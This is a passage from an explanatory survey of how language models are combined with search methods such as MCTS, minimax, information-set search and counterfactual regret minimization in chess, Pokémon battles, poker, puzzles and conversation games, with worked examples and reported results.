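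In a single call, the model can take a position and a move, write the resulting position, list the legal moves and rate each one. It rates a move by assigning a probability to each of the 64 ranges. Averaging the ranges, weighted by these probabilities, worked better than taking the most likely one and raised the model's chess rating without search from 2875 to 2923. When two moves will both most likely lead to a draw, the average can still distinguish them if one has a better chance of winning.

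The DeepMind model made very few errors tracking chess positions. On puzzles from the chess site Lichess, 99.9% of its chosen moves were legal, and 100.0% of the positions it wrote after a move were correct, after rounding. On randomly generated boards, some of which no legal game could reach, both figures were 99.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 85% in the tests by Świechowski and colleagues, though it had to work from formal rules. The DeepMind model was not simply recalling games, since almost none of the positions it met between moves 20 and 50 in the evaluation were in its training data.

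The search used the language model's move ratings to set both the priors and the position values. For the priors, the program divided 95% of the probability among the five best-rated moves, with more for higher ratings, and spread the other 5% evenly over all legal moves. The value of a new position was the rating of its best move. Each simulation therefore needed at most one model call.

This design makes the search depend heavily on one set of ratings. In a position with 30 legal moves, a move outside the top five gets a prior of about 0.17%, so a small search will seldom try it. If the model underrates a strong sacrifice, the low rating also keeps the search from correcting the mistake.

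The table shows how the ratings changed with the number of simulations per move. The chess ratings are estimates on an external scale. In the other columns, zero is the rating of a simple MCTS program that runs 100 random playouts, so ratings in different columns are not comparable.

| Simulations per move | Chess | Chess960 | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2923 | 1278 | 98 | 713 |
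| 100 | 2988 | 1377 | 342 | 884 |
| 250 | 3088 | 1432 | 428 | 1002 |
| 500 | 3131 | 1506 | 445 | 1048 |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 1561 | 499 | – |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 1602 | – | – |

In chess, 100 simulations added 65 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of 59% against the same model without search. With 2,000 simulations, the gain was 286 points, for an expected score of 84%. Stockfish at its highest setting was still well ahead, at 3474.

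Search helped most in Connect Four, where the model alone was slightly better than random playouts and 100 simulations added 244 points. Part of the gain in Connect Four and Hex may come from a difference in scoring. The versions with search used the average of the 64 ranges, while the versions without search used the most likely one. In chess, that difference alone accounted for 48 points.

The external chess ratings are estimates. The researchers rated all the players in their own tournament, where the gap between no search and 2,000 simulations was 340 points. They fitted a straight line to convert these ratings to the scale used in published ratings of Stockfish's settings. Those published ratings come from fast games, but a search with 2,000 simulations took about 12 minutes per move.

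The study also does not measure what an exact simulator adds. In chess, Chess960 and Connect Four, the model tracked every position itself, even during search. The program discarded any answer it could not parse, but it would have accepted a well-formed answer with a piece on the wrong square. Only Hex used a game engine for positions and legal moves, because the model had not been trained enough to track them. The study did not run any game both with and without a game engine, so its results cannot separate the effect of correct positions from that of search.

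The results also do not show that a general-purpose model would gain as much. The DeepMind model cannot hold a conversation, and its ratings come from billions of examples scored by strong programs. Few tasks outside games have a program that can supply such scores.

### Search trained into a single answer

Schultz and colleagues also trained the model to search within one answer, without an outside program controlling the search. They built minimax trees, rather than MCTS trees, from positions scored by Stockfish, wrote them out as text, and trained the model further on a mixture of 40% search trees and 60% the original kind of data. The model writes down a position, rates its moves, follows the best few in turn, and passes the resulting values back to the first move. The prompt sets how many moves to follow at each position and how many levels deep to go.

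In one example, the model initially rated a move to d6 highest. After following its top three moves one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. The model produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, and its playing strength rose as the trees grew. The researchers stopped these games as soon as one side had an advantage of 12 pawns, because the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in won positions. The playing-strength ratings therefore don't measure how well the model finishes won games.

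General-purpose models also write out possible continuations when they reason, but they seem to make less use of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, studied 14 open-weight models playing a version of four-in-a-row on a board of four rows and nine columns. The researchers used GPT-5 to turn each written analysis into a tree of the moves the model considered. On average, the deepest line in a model's analysis was 1.0 to 3.5 moves long, counting both players' moves, compared with four to six for human players in earlier research.

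The researchers then tried to predict each model's move from its tree using two formulas. The first passed values back from the deepest positions by minimax. The second scored only the position immediately after each candidate move. The second formula predicted the moves better for every model they fitted. On turns where only one formula was right, the second was right 1,236 times and the first 512 times.

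Both formulas scored positions by simple features such as three pieces in a row, so poor scoring of deep positions could explain some of the difference. Removing paragraphs from the models' reasoning was a more direct test, and it also suggested that the choice depended mostly on the shallow part of the analysis. In MCTS, by contrast, the program backs up every value by a fixed rule, so deeper results always affect the first move.

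### General-purpose models with exact rules

Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu (2025), in *LLM-First Search*, used GPT-4o to supply the priors and values for PUCT, while ordinary code applied the rules and listed the valid actions. They tested this on Sudoku and Countdown, a puzzle like the Game of 24 but with a different target each time. They also tested their own method, in which the model itself decides after each step whether to continue or return to an earlier alternative.

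| Puzzle | PUCT, c = 0.5 | PUCT, c = 1.0 | PUCT, c = 2.5 | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 5 numbers | 60.0% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 63.2% |
| Countdown, 7 numbers | 32.6% | 33.3% | 24.4% | 47.4% |
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 100% | 2.2% | 0% | 96.8% |
| Sudoku, 6 × 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |

The exploration constant c hardly mattered in the shorter Countdown puzzles, but on the small Sudoku board, doubling it from 0.5 to 1.0 cut the success rate from 100% to 2.2%. Solving a Sudoku takes many placements in a row, and the larger exploration bonus probably kept sending the search back to alternatives near the start, so it ran out of tokens before filling the board.

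PUCT with c = 0.5 solved more of the seven-number Countdown puzzles (41%) when it used o3-mini, a stronger model, but fewer of the small Sudoku boards (91%). The researchers suspect that o3-mini overestimated the values of states. When o3-mini directed the search itself, it did much better on the hard puzzles, solving 79% of the seven-number puzzles and 25% of the larger Sudoku boards.

This experiment compares ways to steer a search, and does not include either model answering without one.

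A language model's general knowledge is more useful in text adventures. In *Monte Carlo Planning with Large Language Model for Text-Based Game Agents*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2025) ran PUCT on the engines of nine such games. They computed the priors from the probabilities GPT-3.5 gave to each valid command, flattening them so that a command with a probability near zero still got about a seventh as much weight as one with a probability near one. They estimated the values with random playouts.

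The method also gives the model a memory. The prompt includes the latest events, and the model writes a short lesson for later simulations whenever one ends in defeat. The table compares the method's results on four games with those of PUCT-RL, which has no language model and learns its priors over several rounds of search.

| Game | GPT-3.5 alone | PUCT-RL | Full method | Without memory, at a fixed search depth |
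|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zork1 | 0 | 38.2 | 48.7 | 31.7 |
| Deephome | 1 | 28.6 | 67.0 | 51.0 |
| Detective | 30 | 322 | 346.7 | 320 |
| Ztuu | 0 | 5 | 23.7 | 6.3 |

How much the language model's priors helped varied by game. In Zork1, the version without memory scored about the same as PUCT-RL's 31.9 in its first round of search, before PUCT-RL had learned from its own games. In Deephome, the same version scored far more than PUCT-RL did after all its training.

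One decision in Zork1 shows how the lessons helped. Opening a trap door earns points at once, but a player who goes down without a light dies. Without the lessons, the trap door had the highest average value and the search chose it. With a lesson about bringing a light, the search used 252 of its 350 visits on taking the lantern, which earns nothing immediately, and chose that instead.

The large gap between GPT-3.5 alone and the full method is partly due to the search's access to the simulator. Within its budget, the search could try actions, including fatal ones, and use the results to choose a move, while GPT-3.5 alone could not take back a move. PUCT-RL is a fairer comparison because it could explore in the same way. GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than the models of late 2026, which would probably supply better priors but would also leave fewer mistakes for the search to correct.

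### Search without a language model

Programs without a language model give some idea of how much of the gain comes from search. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) tested one on ten modern board games, in matches against two language models at a time. The program scored moves by simple rules written for each game. It averaged 10.0% on the study's main measure of success when it followed these rules with an occasional random move, and 44.6% when it used them to guide playouts in an MCTS variant for hidden information. The search ran up to 1,024 simulations on the game's own simulator.

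Search adds less to a player that is already strong. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDefect*, trained neural networks to play Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which the player builds a deck and survives a series of fights. Each network learned from 1.3 to 6.7 billion decisions made in the real game's code. Without search, the networks won 62% to 77% of runs at the highest standard difficulty, depending on the character.

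The researchers then used the networks to guide a search in the hardest fights. The search sampled new random outcomes instead of using the hidden order of the cards. For three characters, they used the search only in the two final fights, and it raised the win rate by 2.7 to 3.6 percentage points. For three others, on a newer version of the game, they used it in every boss and elite fight, and it raised the win rate by 4.5 to 5.8 points.

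### Language models that rewrite the search

A language model can also improve the search program before the game begins. In September 2026, Li, Schultz and colleagues did this with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*. AlphaEvolve gives a language model a program to edit, runs the edited version, and uses the versions that score well as starting points for further edits. Li, Schultz and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash as the language model.

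The researchers divided a game-playing program into two parts. One part contains the general rules of the search, such as how to select moves and back up values, and has to work in every game. The other contains knowledge about a single game, including code that computes priors and values. Gemini wrote the code for both parts, so the language model determines the priors and values without being called during play.

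A good evaluator can make a poor search look strong, so the researchers compared each new search with PUCT, using the same game knowledge for both. They measured the new search's gain over PUCT as a fraction of the largest possible gain. For example, if PUCT averages 0.6 in a game where the maximum is 1, a search that averages 0.7 has achieved a quarter of the possible gain of 0.4.

The researchers ran this process five separate times on 50 games, then compared the resulting searches with 15 established versions of MCTS. Every program had 50 milliseconds per move. The table gives the average share of games in which the new search ranked above PUCT.

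| Test games | Number of games | New search ranked above PUCT |
|---|---|---|
| Games used to develop the search | 50 | 65.2% |
| Other games designed by people | 19 | 62.2% |
| Games generated from written rules | 360 | 70.4% |
| Games with trained neural networks as evaluators | 17 | 52.9% |

The advantage held on games not used in development. But when neural networks supplied the priors and values, the new search and PUCT performed about equally well. These percentages measure how often one search ranked higher, not by how much.

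The most consistent of the five searches still resembles PUCT. It makes the exploration bonus slightly larger when there are more legal moves, by about 3% with 2 moves and 26% with 200. It also changes the value it assumes for an untried move. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, that value is

0.5 − √(1 − P) × (0.1 + 0.4 N / (100 + N)).

The search therefore assigns an untried move a lower value the more times it has visited the position. If the move's prior is 0.3, its value is 0.39 after 10 visits and 0.11 after 1,000. Removing the new features one at a time always reduced performance in the games with neural networks, but had mixed effects elsewhere.

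Better search rules could not make up for a weak evaluator. The new search lost nearly every game against single-game programs set to medium or high difficulty. At the easiest settings, it scored at most 7% in chess, at most 10% in Go on a small board, and 32% to 41% in Othello.

The same four researchers had applied AlphaEvolve earlier in the year to counterfactual regret minimization, a family of methods for games with hidden information. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the rules such a method uses to learn from its past choices. The researchers measured how much a perfect opponent could gain against the resulting strategies. The new algorithm ranked among the top three on all 18 training and test games and first on 15.

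Much of the algorithm's code was useful mainly on the four games used to develop it. The researchers made a simpler version that kept only three of its ideas, including leaving the first 500 rounds out of its average strategy. On the four development games, a perfect opponent could typically gain about six times as much against the simpler version as against the original, but on the other 14 games it could gain about 24% less.

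## Opponents, hidden information and counterfactual regret

An exact simulator returns the right next state only if it receives the full current state and every player's action. A chess program has both, because the whole board is visible and the search can try each reply in turn. In a Pokémon battle, the two players choose at the same time, and neither knows the exact strength of the other's team. In poker, the opponent's cards are hidden. A program has to guess the missing inputs before it can simulate either game, and if it guesses wrong, even an exact simulator returns the wrong next state.

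### Planning for the worst reply

Minimax avoids predicting the opponent's action by planning for the worst reply. If a is the player's action, b the opponent's and V(s′) the value of the state that follows, the choice for one turn is

a* = arg max over a of min over b of E[V(s′)],

where E averages over chance events such as a missed attack. Suppose both players in a Pokémon battle can either attack or switch to another Pokémon, and the player's chances of winning are as follows.

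| Player's action | Opponent attacks | Opponent switches | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 30% | 90% | 30% |
| Switch | 70% | 40% | 40% |

Minimax picks the switch, which wins at least 40% of the time. But against an opponent who switches half the time, attacking is better because it wins 60% of the time, while switching wins 55%.

The rule also assumes that the opponent sees the player's action before replying. That is true in chess but not here, so the player can benefit from keeping the action hidden. A player who chooses at random, attacking one time in three and switching otherwise, wins about 57% of the time whatever the opponent does. This is a *mixed strategy*, and it guarantees a higher win rate than either action alone. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy, which is often mixed. A search that always returns one fixed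 action cannot guarantee the 57% win rate in this example.

### PokéChamp

*PokéChamp* (Karten, Nguyen and Jin, 2025) is the best-known combination of minimax and a language model. It plays Pokémon battles in which each player has six Pokémon, with one in play at a time, and wins by reducing all the opponent's Pokémon to zero health. The language model, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, had no extra training for the game.

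1. Code estimates the opponent's hidden strengths from records of past battles, and the model adjusts the estimates to fit the current one.
2. The model proposes a few actions. Code adds the best attack according to a one-step lookahead and the switch that Abyssal, a rule-based program, would make.
3. The model predicts a few likely replies.
4. A local copy of the battle simulator Pokémon Showdown computes what follows from each pair of action and reply.
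5. After a set number of turns, the model scores the positions reached, and code passes the scores back by minimax.

The simulator needs to know how much damage each attack does:

Damage = ((0.4 × Level + 2) × Power × A/D ÷ 50 + 2) × M

Here A is the attacker's attack value, D is the defender's defense value, and M is the product of several modifiers. One modifier is 1.5 if the attack has the same type as the Pokémon using it. Another ranges from 0.25 to 4 depending on the attack's type and the defender's, and a third is a random number between 0.85 and 1.

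A level-100 Pokémon with an attack value of 300 uses an attack of power 90 against a defense of 200. The part in brackets is 42 × 90 × 1.5 ÷ 50 + 2 = 115.4. If the attack matches its user's type and does double damage to the defender's type, the damage is 115.4 × 1.5 × 2 = 346 with the highest random number and 294 with the lowest, so a defender with 290 health is certain to faint.

But the player cannot see the defense value. If it is 280 instead of 200, the same attack does between 212 and 249 damage and the defender is certain to survive. The formula is exact in both cases, so the accuracy of the forecast depends on the estimate of D. Porimon also puts damage figures in its prompt, and Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on a calculator from the Smogon player community.

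PokéChamp converts damage into the number of turns each attack needs to knock out the opposing Pokémon. In one example prompt, the player's Dragapult needs at least five turns to knock out a Primarina, which can knock out Dragapult in two. The model can therefore identify the danger of staying in without doing the arithmetic. To save time, the search replaces random outcomes with their expected values, which can cause the same kind of error as the averages in the fight with two attacks.

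### Win rates against the same program

Karten and colleagues measured several players against Abyssal in the most popular current format, where players bring their own teams.

| Player | Language model | Wins against Abyssal |
|---|---|---|
| PokéChamp | GPT-4o | 84% |
| PokéChamp | Llama 3.1 8B | 56% |
| One-step lookahead | None | 44% |
| PokéLLMon, an earlier agent without the search | GPT-4o | 40% |
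| Always the most powerful attack | None | 16% |
| Random | None | 0% |

The version Karten and colleagues published at a machine-learning conference in July 2025 has the same figures as their preprint. They played at least 25 battles for each pair of players, and every percentage in the table is a multiple of four, as it would be with exactly 25 battles. If there were 25, PokéLLMon won 10 and the lookahead program won 11, so those two are about equally good. PokéChamp won 21, and luck is unlikely to explain that many wins.

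The comparison suggests that neither the language model nor the lookahead performs well alone. It does not isolate the effect of the tree search, though, because no version removes only the search. PokéChamp also has the damage figures, the statistics from past battles and a switch suggested by Abyssal, its opponent. In a separate test of 1,000 battles with one Pokémon on each side, PokéChamp won 86% and PokéLLMon 76%. These battles don't allow switching, and the researchers credit the difference largely to the one-step lookahead.

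The size of the advantage also depends on the format. When both sides had the same team and could not use a rule that lets a Pokémon change type, PokéChamp with GPT-4o won 90% of its games against Abyssal, PokéLLMon won 60% and the lookahead program won 56%. In an older format with random teams and a temporary power boost, the same three players won 56%, 36% and 16%.

PokéChamp played people online in September 2024 and lost about a third of its games by running out of time. Players had 150 seconds for the whole battle, with up to 15 more added per turn. It won 76% of the remaining games, or roughly half of all the games it played. Karten and colleagues estimate that its rating would be 1300 to 1500 without the losses on time, which would place it among the top 10% to 30% of players. That estimate applies only when PokéChamp has enough time to choose its moves, which timed games against people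 don't guarantee.

### Predicting the reply

Karten and colleagues tested the predictions against recorded human games at four skill levels. The model's first guess at the opponent's action was right only 13% to 16% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a random guess. Its five best guesses included the actual action only 39% to 53% of the time.

Minimax depends on the list of replies including the most harmful one, not the most likely one, so these figures do not translate directly into bad moves. In the example with two actions each, if the model predicts only an attack, switching appears to give the player a 70% chance of winning, but an opponent who also switches would reduce that to 40%. Adding more replies reduces this risk but takes more time, and it can make the search too cautious because it plans for replies that nobody would choose.

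Human opponents found a weakness of this kind during live demonstrations. People who knew they were facing PokéChamp beat it by switching constantly. In one battle, it kept choosing Focus Blast while the opponent alternated between two Pokémon that resist the attack. PokéChamp also did badly against defensive teams that win slowly over many turns, because its search did not extend far enough ahead to capture the benefit of staying in.

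Newer models still have difficulty predicting an opponent's next move. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) had language models play a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The opponents were programs that learn from the model's past choices, so the researchers knew exactly what each opponent predicted and how likely it was to choose each place.

When GPT-5.4 was given the opponent's actual expectation, it chose the best option in 96.3% of 54 decisions, up from 66.7% without it. Its forecasts did not clearly improve when it had to write its own estimate of that expectation first. Jev, by contrast, did much better in the payoff games when it wrote down its own predictions. This is probably because a table of payoffs was enough to predict Jev's opponents, while the hide-and-seek opponents changed every round, so GPT-5.4 had to infer their state from the history.

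### Searching when the cards are hidden

A player who knows an opponent's habits still doesn't know the hidden state. An *information set* contains all the game histories that a player cannot tell apart. In poker, histories with the same bets and the same hand for the player are in the same information set whatever the opponent holds, so the player must use the same strategy in all of them.

A small poker game shows how this affects a search. The pot holds 1 chip. The player has a queen, and the opponent is equally likely to have a king or a jack. The opponent can check, in which case the higher card wins the pot, or bet 1 chip. After a bet, the player can fold or call with 1 chip. Calling gains 2 chips against a jack and loses 1 against a king, while folding gains nothing.

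If the opponent always bets with the king but only a quarter of the time with the jack, a bet comes from a king 80% of the time, and calling loses 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 chips on average. Dealing the hidden card at random would instead give an estimated gain of 0.5 chips, the average of 2 and −1. The simulator computes every showdown correctly in both calculations, which differ only in the probabilities of the hidden cards.

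A second error arises when the program deals the hidden cards many times, solves each deal as if all the cards were visible, and averages the results. Suppose a player can either accept a position that wins 80% of the time or go on to choose between two doors, one of which hides a win. Each simulated deal reveals the right door, so the search values the second option at 100%, but the real player has to guess and wins half the time. The search overvalues this option because it uses different plans in situations that the player cannot distinguish.

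*Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse, 2012) addresses this second error by building a tree of information sets instead of game states. The program starts each simulation by sampling a hidden state consistent with the player's observations. The simulation then runs as in ordinary MCTS, except that it follows only moves legal in the sampled state and records the result for every information set on the path.

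All the samples share one set of statistics, so the choice between the two doors is a single decision. Half of the samples put the win behind each door, so both doors average 50% and the search chooses the safe position.

The method still needs a good way to sample the hidden state. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote this sampler as code. The sampler proposes a complete history, including the hidden deals, and an automatic test replays it to check that it produces what the player saw. In Leduc hold'em, a simplified poker game, the samples always passed on new test positions. In gin rummy, where the model's code for the rules was also faulty, they passed only 54% of the time.

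Passing the test shows that a history is possible, but not how likely it is. Lehrach and colleagues assume that an opponent is equally likely to choose any legal action. In the game with the queen, the opponent would then bet equally often with a king or a jack, so the sampler would return each card half the time and calling would look profitable. Correcting that requires a model of how the opponent plays with each card.

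### Why strong players bluff at random

The right model of the opponent depends in turn on how the player responds. If the player always folds to a bet, the opponent should bet with every jack. But then half of all bets are bluffs, so the player should always call. Once the player always calls, the opponent should stop bluffing and the player should go back to folding, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

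In the equilibrium, the opponent bluffs with half of the jacks. A third of the bets are then bluffs, so calling gains 2 chips a third of the time and loses 1 the rest, which averages zero, the same as folding. The player calls half the time, so bluffing with a jack also averages zero, because it wins 1 chip as often as it loses 1. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026) explains why this equality holds in general. If one action in a mix were worth more than another, the player could gain by choosing it more often, so the strategies would not be in equilibrium.

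This makes it hard to learn equilibrium play by asking for the best action in each situation. Calling and folding have the same value here, yet a player who always does one of them is easy to beat. The right frequency for each action depends on the whole strategy, including how the player would act with hands they do not hold.

Language models mix their actions too little. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested them without tools over 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to equilibrium. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands after an adjustment for luck, compared with about 65 for folding every hand. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening raise, it re-raised only with its very best hands and called with almost all the others, so an observant opponent could infer a strong hand from a re-raise.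 It also misread about 2% of its hands, usually by mistaking two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit.

The benchmark understates how much predictable play can lose, because GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who plays only rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses every round to one who notices and plays paper. The loss of 16 big blinds comes from actions that lose money even against a fixed strategy.

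### Counterfactual regret minimization

*Counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007 in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, finds such mixed strategies by repeated play. The *regret* for an action is how much more it would have earned than what the player actually did. The program adds up each action's regret over many rounds and then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals, a rule called *regret matching*. If R(a) is the total for action a, its next probability is

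max(R(a), 0) ÷ sum over all actions b of max(R(b), 0).

When no total is positive, the program chooses evenly.

Suppose a player starts with rock and the opponent plays paper. Rock loses 1 point, paper would have tied, and scissors would have won 1, so the regrets are 0, 1 and 2. Dividing each regret by the total of 3 gives the next mix, which is no rock, one third paper and two thirds scissors. If the opponent then plays rock, this mix earns 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3 on average, and the program compares each action's payoff with that average.

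| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff against paper | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Regret after playing rock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second mix | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Payoff against rock | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Regret after playing the second mix | 1/3 | 4/3 | −2/3 |
| Total regret | 1/3 | 7/3 | 4/3 |
| Third mix | 1/12 | 7/12 | 1/3 |

A single mix in this sequence can be a poor strategy, and the second one never plays rock. But when both players in a zero-sum game follow the rule, the average of their mixes over all rounds approaches an equilibrium, which in this game means playing each action a third of the time. If each player's average regret per round is below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by departing from their average strategy while the other keeps to theirs. The bound on average regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many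 rounds. One of AlphaEvolve's programs dropped the first 500 rounds from the average, which removes the mixes from before the strategies settle.

Poker adds hidden cards and several decisions in a row. CFR keeps a separate set of regrets for every information set I and computes the value of an action there as

v(I, a) = sum over histories h in I of π(h) × u(h, a).

Here u(h, a) is the player's expected payoff after taking action a in history h. The weight π(h) is the probability that chance and the opponent would produce that history. It leaves out the probability of the player's own earlier actions, as if the player had deliberately tried to reach the decision. That assumption makes the value *counterfactual*. Without it, a decision that the player's current strategy rarely reaches would produce almost no regret, and the program would hardly learn how to play it.

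In the game with the queen, the probability that the opponent has a king and bets is 0.5, and the probability that the opponent has a jack and bets is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The value of calling is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.125 × 2 = −0.25, and the value of folding is 0. If the player currently calls half the time, that strategy is worth −0.125, so the regret is −0.125 for calling and 0.125 for folding. After this first update, the player always folds. Bluffing with a jack then always wins the pot, so the opponent's regret for not bluffing rises and the opponent bluffs more often, until calling is worth more than folding.

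Trying alternative moves in a copy of a game is narrower than CFR because the copy keeps the hidden cards fixed. A poker player who folded to a bluff could learn from such a replay that calling would have won 2 chips. CFR also considers the case where the opponent had the king, weights each case by how often it would occur, and repeats the calculation as both strategies change. This produces a strategy for every decision in the game rather than an evaluation of one move.

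This needs an exact simulator of the rules and payoffs and, in large games, a great deal of computation. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gives the game tree of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em as more than 10¹⁶⁴ positions. Libratus, a program that beat top professionals at this game, required over 15 million hours of processor time. Modern solvers therefore simplify the game, look ahead only to a limited depth, or estimate the remaining value with a neural network.

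### Poker models that use a solver

A language model can avoid most of this work by asking an existing solver for the answer. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to do this in a system called ToolPoker. The model writes a query, and a single tool returns the solver's action along with figures such as the hand's chance of winning. The model then explains the decision and gives its action. They first trained the model on examples of such queries, then rewarded it for matching the solver's action, using the tool successfully and following the required format.

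Dai and colleagues also trained a version to play without the tool. It learned first from about 5,000 examples of the solver's decisions with written explanations, then from rewards that graded each action using the solver's regrets. The table shows the chips each version won or lost over 100 games against players trained with CFR.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Leduc hold'em | Limit Texas hold'em |
|---|---|---|
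| Original model | −68.5 | −101.0 |
| Trained on the solver's decisions, no solver during play | −34.0 | −70.2 |
| ToolPoker, with the solver during play | −3.0 | −5.0 |

Training on the solver's decisions taught the model to write like an expert, but it still got basic facts wrong, such as the strength of its hand. Letting it call the solver nearly eliminated its losses. Dai and colleagues attribute the few chips it still lost to occasional failed tool calls, although a difference that small over 100 games could also be luck. The model's playing strength comes from the solver, whose action it learned to repeat. The model adds an explanation, but the results give no evidence that it improves on the solver's choice.

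Wang and colleagues try to turn a poker solver's numbers into rules that a language model can apply. They collected more than 250 million decisions from a commercial solver and trained a decision tree to reproduce its mixed strategies. For a given hand, their program traces the path through the tree to a decision and compares the hand with similar ones that the solver plays differently. The language model receives the resulting rule, but not the solver's probabilities for the hand it is playing.

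Across eight model configurations, the average distance between the model's probabilities and the solver's fell from 0.211 to 0.100. The model's most likely action matched the solver's 76.1% of the time, up from 57.2%. However, the program selects the comparisons using the solver's output for the same hand. The model does not see that output, but someone who wanted such a rule for a new decision would have to run the solver first, and could then use its answer directly.

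PokerSkill uses no solver during play. Code describes the situation, including hand strength, bet sequence and pot size, and selects relevant advice from a library written by human experts. The code also limits the model to reasonable actions. The next table shows results against GTO Wizard AI in big blinds per 100 hands.

| Model | Without the advice | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | −5.7 |
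| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 |

With the advice, all three lost less than Slumbot, a conventional poker program that lost 19.4 per 100 hands to the same opponent. The figure for Claude Opus 4.7 is very uncertain, with a margin of 6.4. The experts had studied solver strategies for years, and the library includes tables of how often to play each starting hand. CFR therefore still shaped the advice through people who had learned from its results, but the program does not need to run it again for each decision. Like the rest of the benchmark, these results do not measure how the models would do against an opponent who learned to exploit them.

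### Solving games made of conversation

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) needs a finite list of actions like the one in poker, which conversation lacks. In the game Werewolf, for example, a few players are secretly werewolves, and everyone argues about whom to vote out. Players can say almost anything, so the game tree has no practical size limit.

*Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game with Iterative Latent Space Policy Optimization* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the possible statements to a manageable number. According to Lehrach and colleagues, the method converts messages from observed games into numerical representations and groups similar ones together. Each group becomes one action in a game tree, and CFR computes a strategy for choosing among the groups. Two accusations in the same group count as the same action even if one is far more convincing,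 so an exact solution to the simplified game can still be wrong for the real one.

*Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) treats instructions to a language model as the actions in a game. A player might, for example, choose between telling the model to write a firm reply or a friendly one. The model then writes the message, which leads to the next state, and a solver computes an equilibrium over the instructions. The model serves as the simulator, with no written rules to determine how people respond, so the equilibrium holds for conversations as the model generates them.

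Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022 to play Diplomacy, separates conversation from strategy more. *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman, 2023) notes that Cicero has a separate planner and that its language model mainly turns the plans into messages. The planner repeatedly shifts its predictions of every player's moves toward moves with higher expected value, with a penalty for straying too far from how people usually play. The penalty matters because Cicero needs human allies, and a strategy that assumes perfectly calculating partners would misjudge them.

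*Strategist* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write and revise strategies, including code that scores positions. Monte Carlo tree search then uses that code in games the program plays against itself, and the results guide the next revision. The paper applies this method to a card-bidding game and to Avalon, a hidden-role game like Werewolf.

Gandhi and colleagues prompt the language model to do the search itself, without an outside search program or equilibrium solver. Their prompt contains worked examples showing how to go through each of the opponent's possible actions, predict the best one for the opponent, and then find the best reply. For larger games, the model can send part of the tree to a fresh copy of itself or use a calculator to find an average or a maximum. With an older OpenAI model, this method gave the right answer in all 35 simple games where both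 players moved at once, compared with 23 when the examples left out the search and 10 when the model answered directly.

The opponent in these games was designed to be naive. It took the same shortcut as Jev, picking the action with the highest average payoff. The prompt described this behavior, so the model only had to do the calculation. Against an opponent who also anticipates the model's reply, the same procedure would predict the wrong action and then choose the best response to that action.

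## When there is no exact simulator

Chess, poker and Pokémon battles have programs that apply their rules exactly, but newly invented card games and financial markets do not. A language model can write the missing simulator as code, which other software then runs. It can also act as the simulator itself by predicting what each action leads to.

### Writing the rules once

*Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024) takes the coding approach to search problems such as the Game of 24. It asks a language model for two functions. The *successor function* takes a state and returns every state that one action can lead to. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, it applies each arithmetic operation to each pair and returns all the resulting sets of three numbers. The *goal test* checks whether the only number left is 24. An ordinary search program can then run both functions as often as it needs without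 calling the language model again.

The written functions solved every puzzle in four collections after only a few model calls per collection, whereas Tree of Thoughts has to call the model at every step of every puzzle.

Katz and colleagues judge a search by whether it is *sound*, meaning every solution it returns is correct, and *complete*, meaning it finds a solution whenever one exists. A successor function that leaves out division makes the search incomplete, because some puzzles need division, while one that uses the same number twice makes it unsound. Tree of Thoughts guarantees neither property, since the model can write a false state or discard a good one.

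In the original method, a person checked the functions and told the model what to fix. *Automating Thought of Search* (Cao, Katz and colleagues, 2026) replaced that person with unit tests, small programs that check a function's output. With this feedback, the models again reached 100% accuracy on every kind of problem, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

These puzzles have one player, no randomness and no hidden information. Their rules are also short enough that a person can check the code by reading it.

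### From five recorded games to a simulator

Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the approach to two-player games, some with chance and hidden information. They used ten games, four of which they invented so that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not have seen them in training. For each game, the procedure runs as follows.

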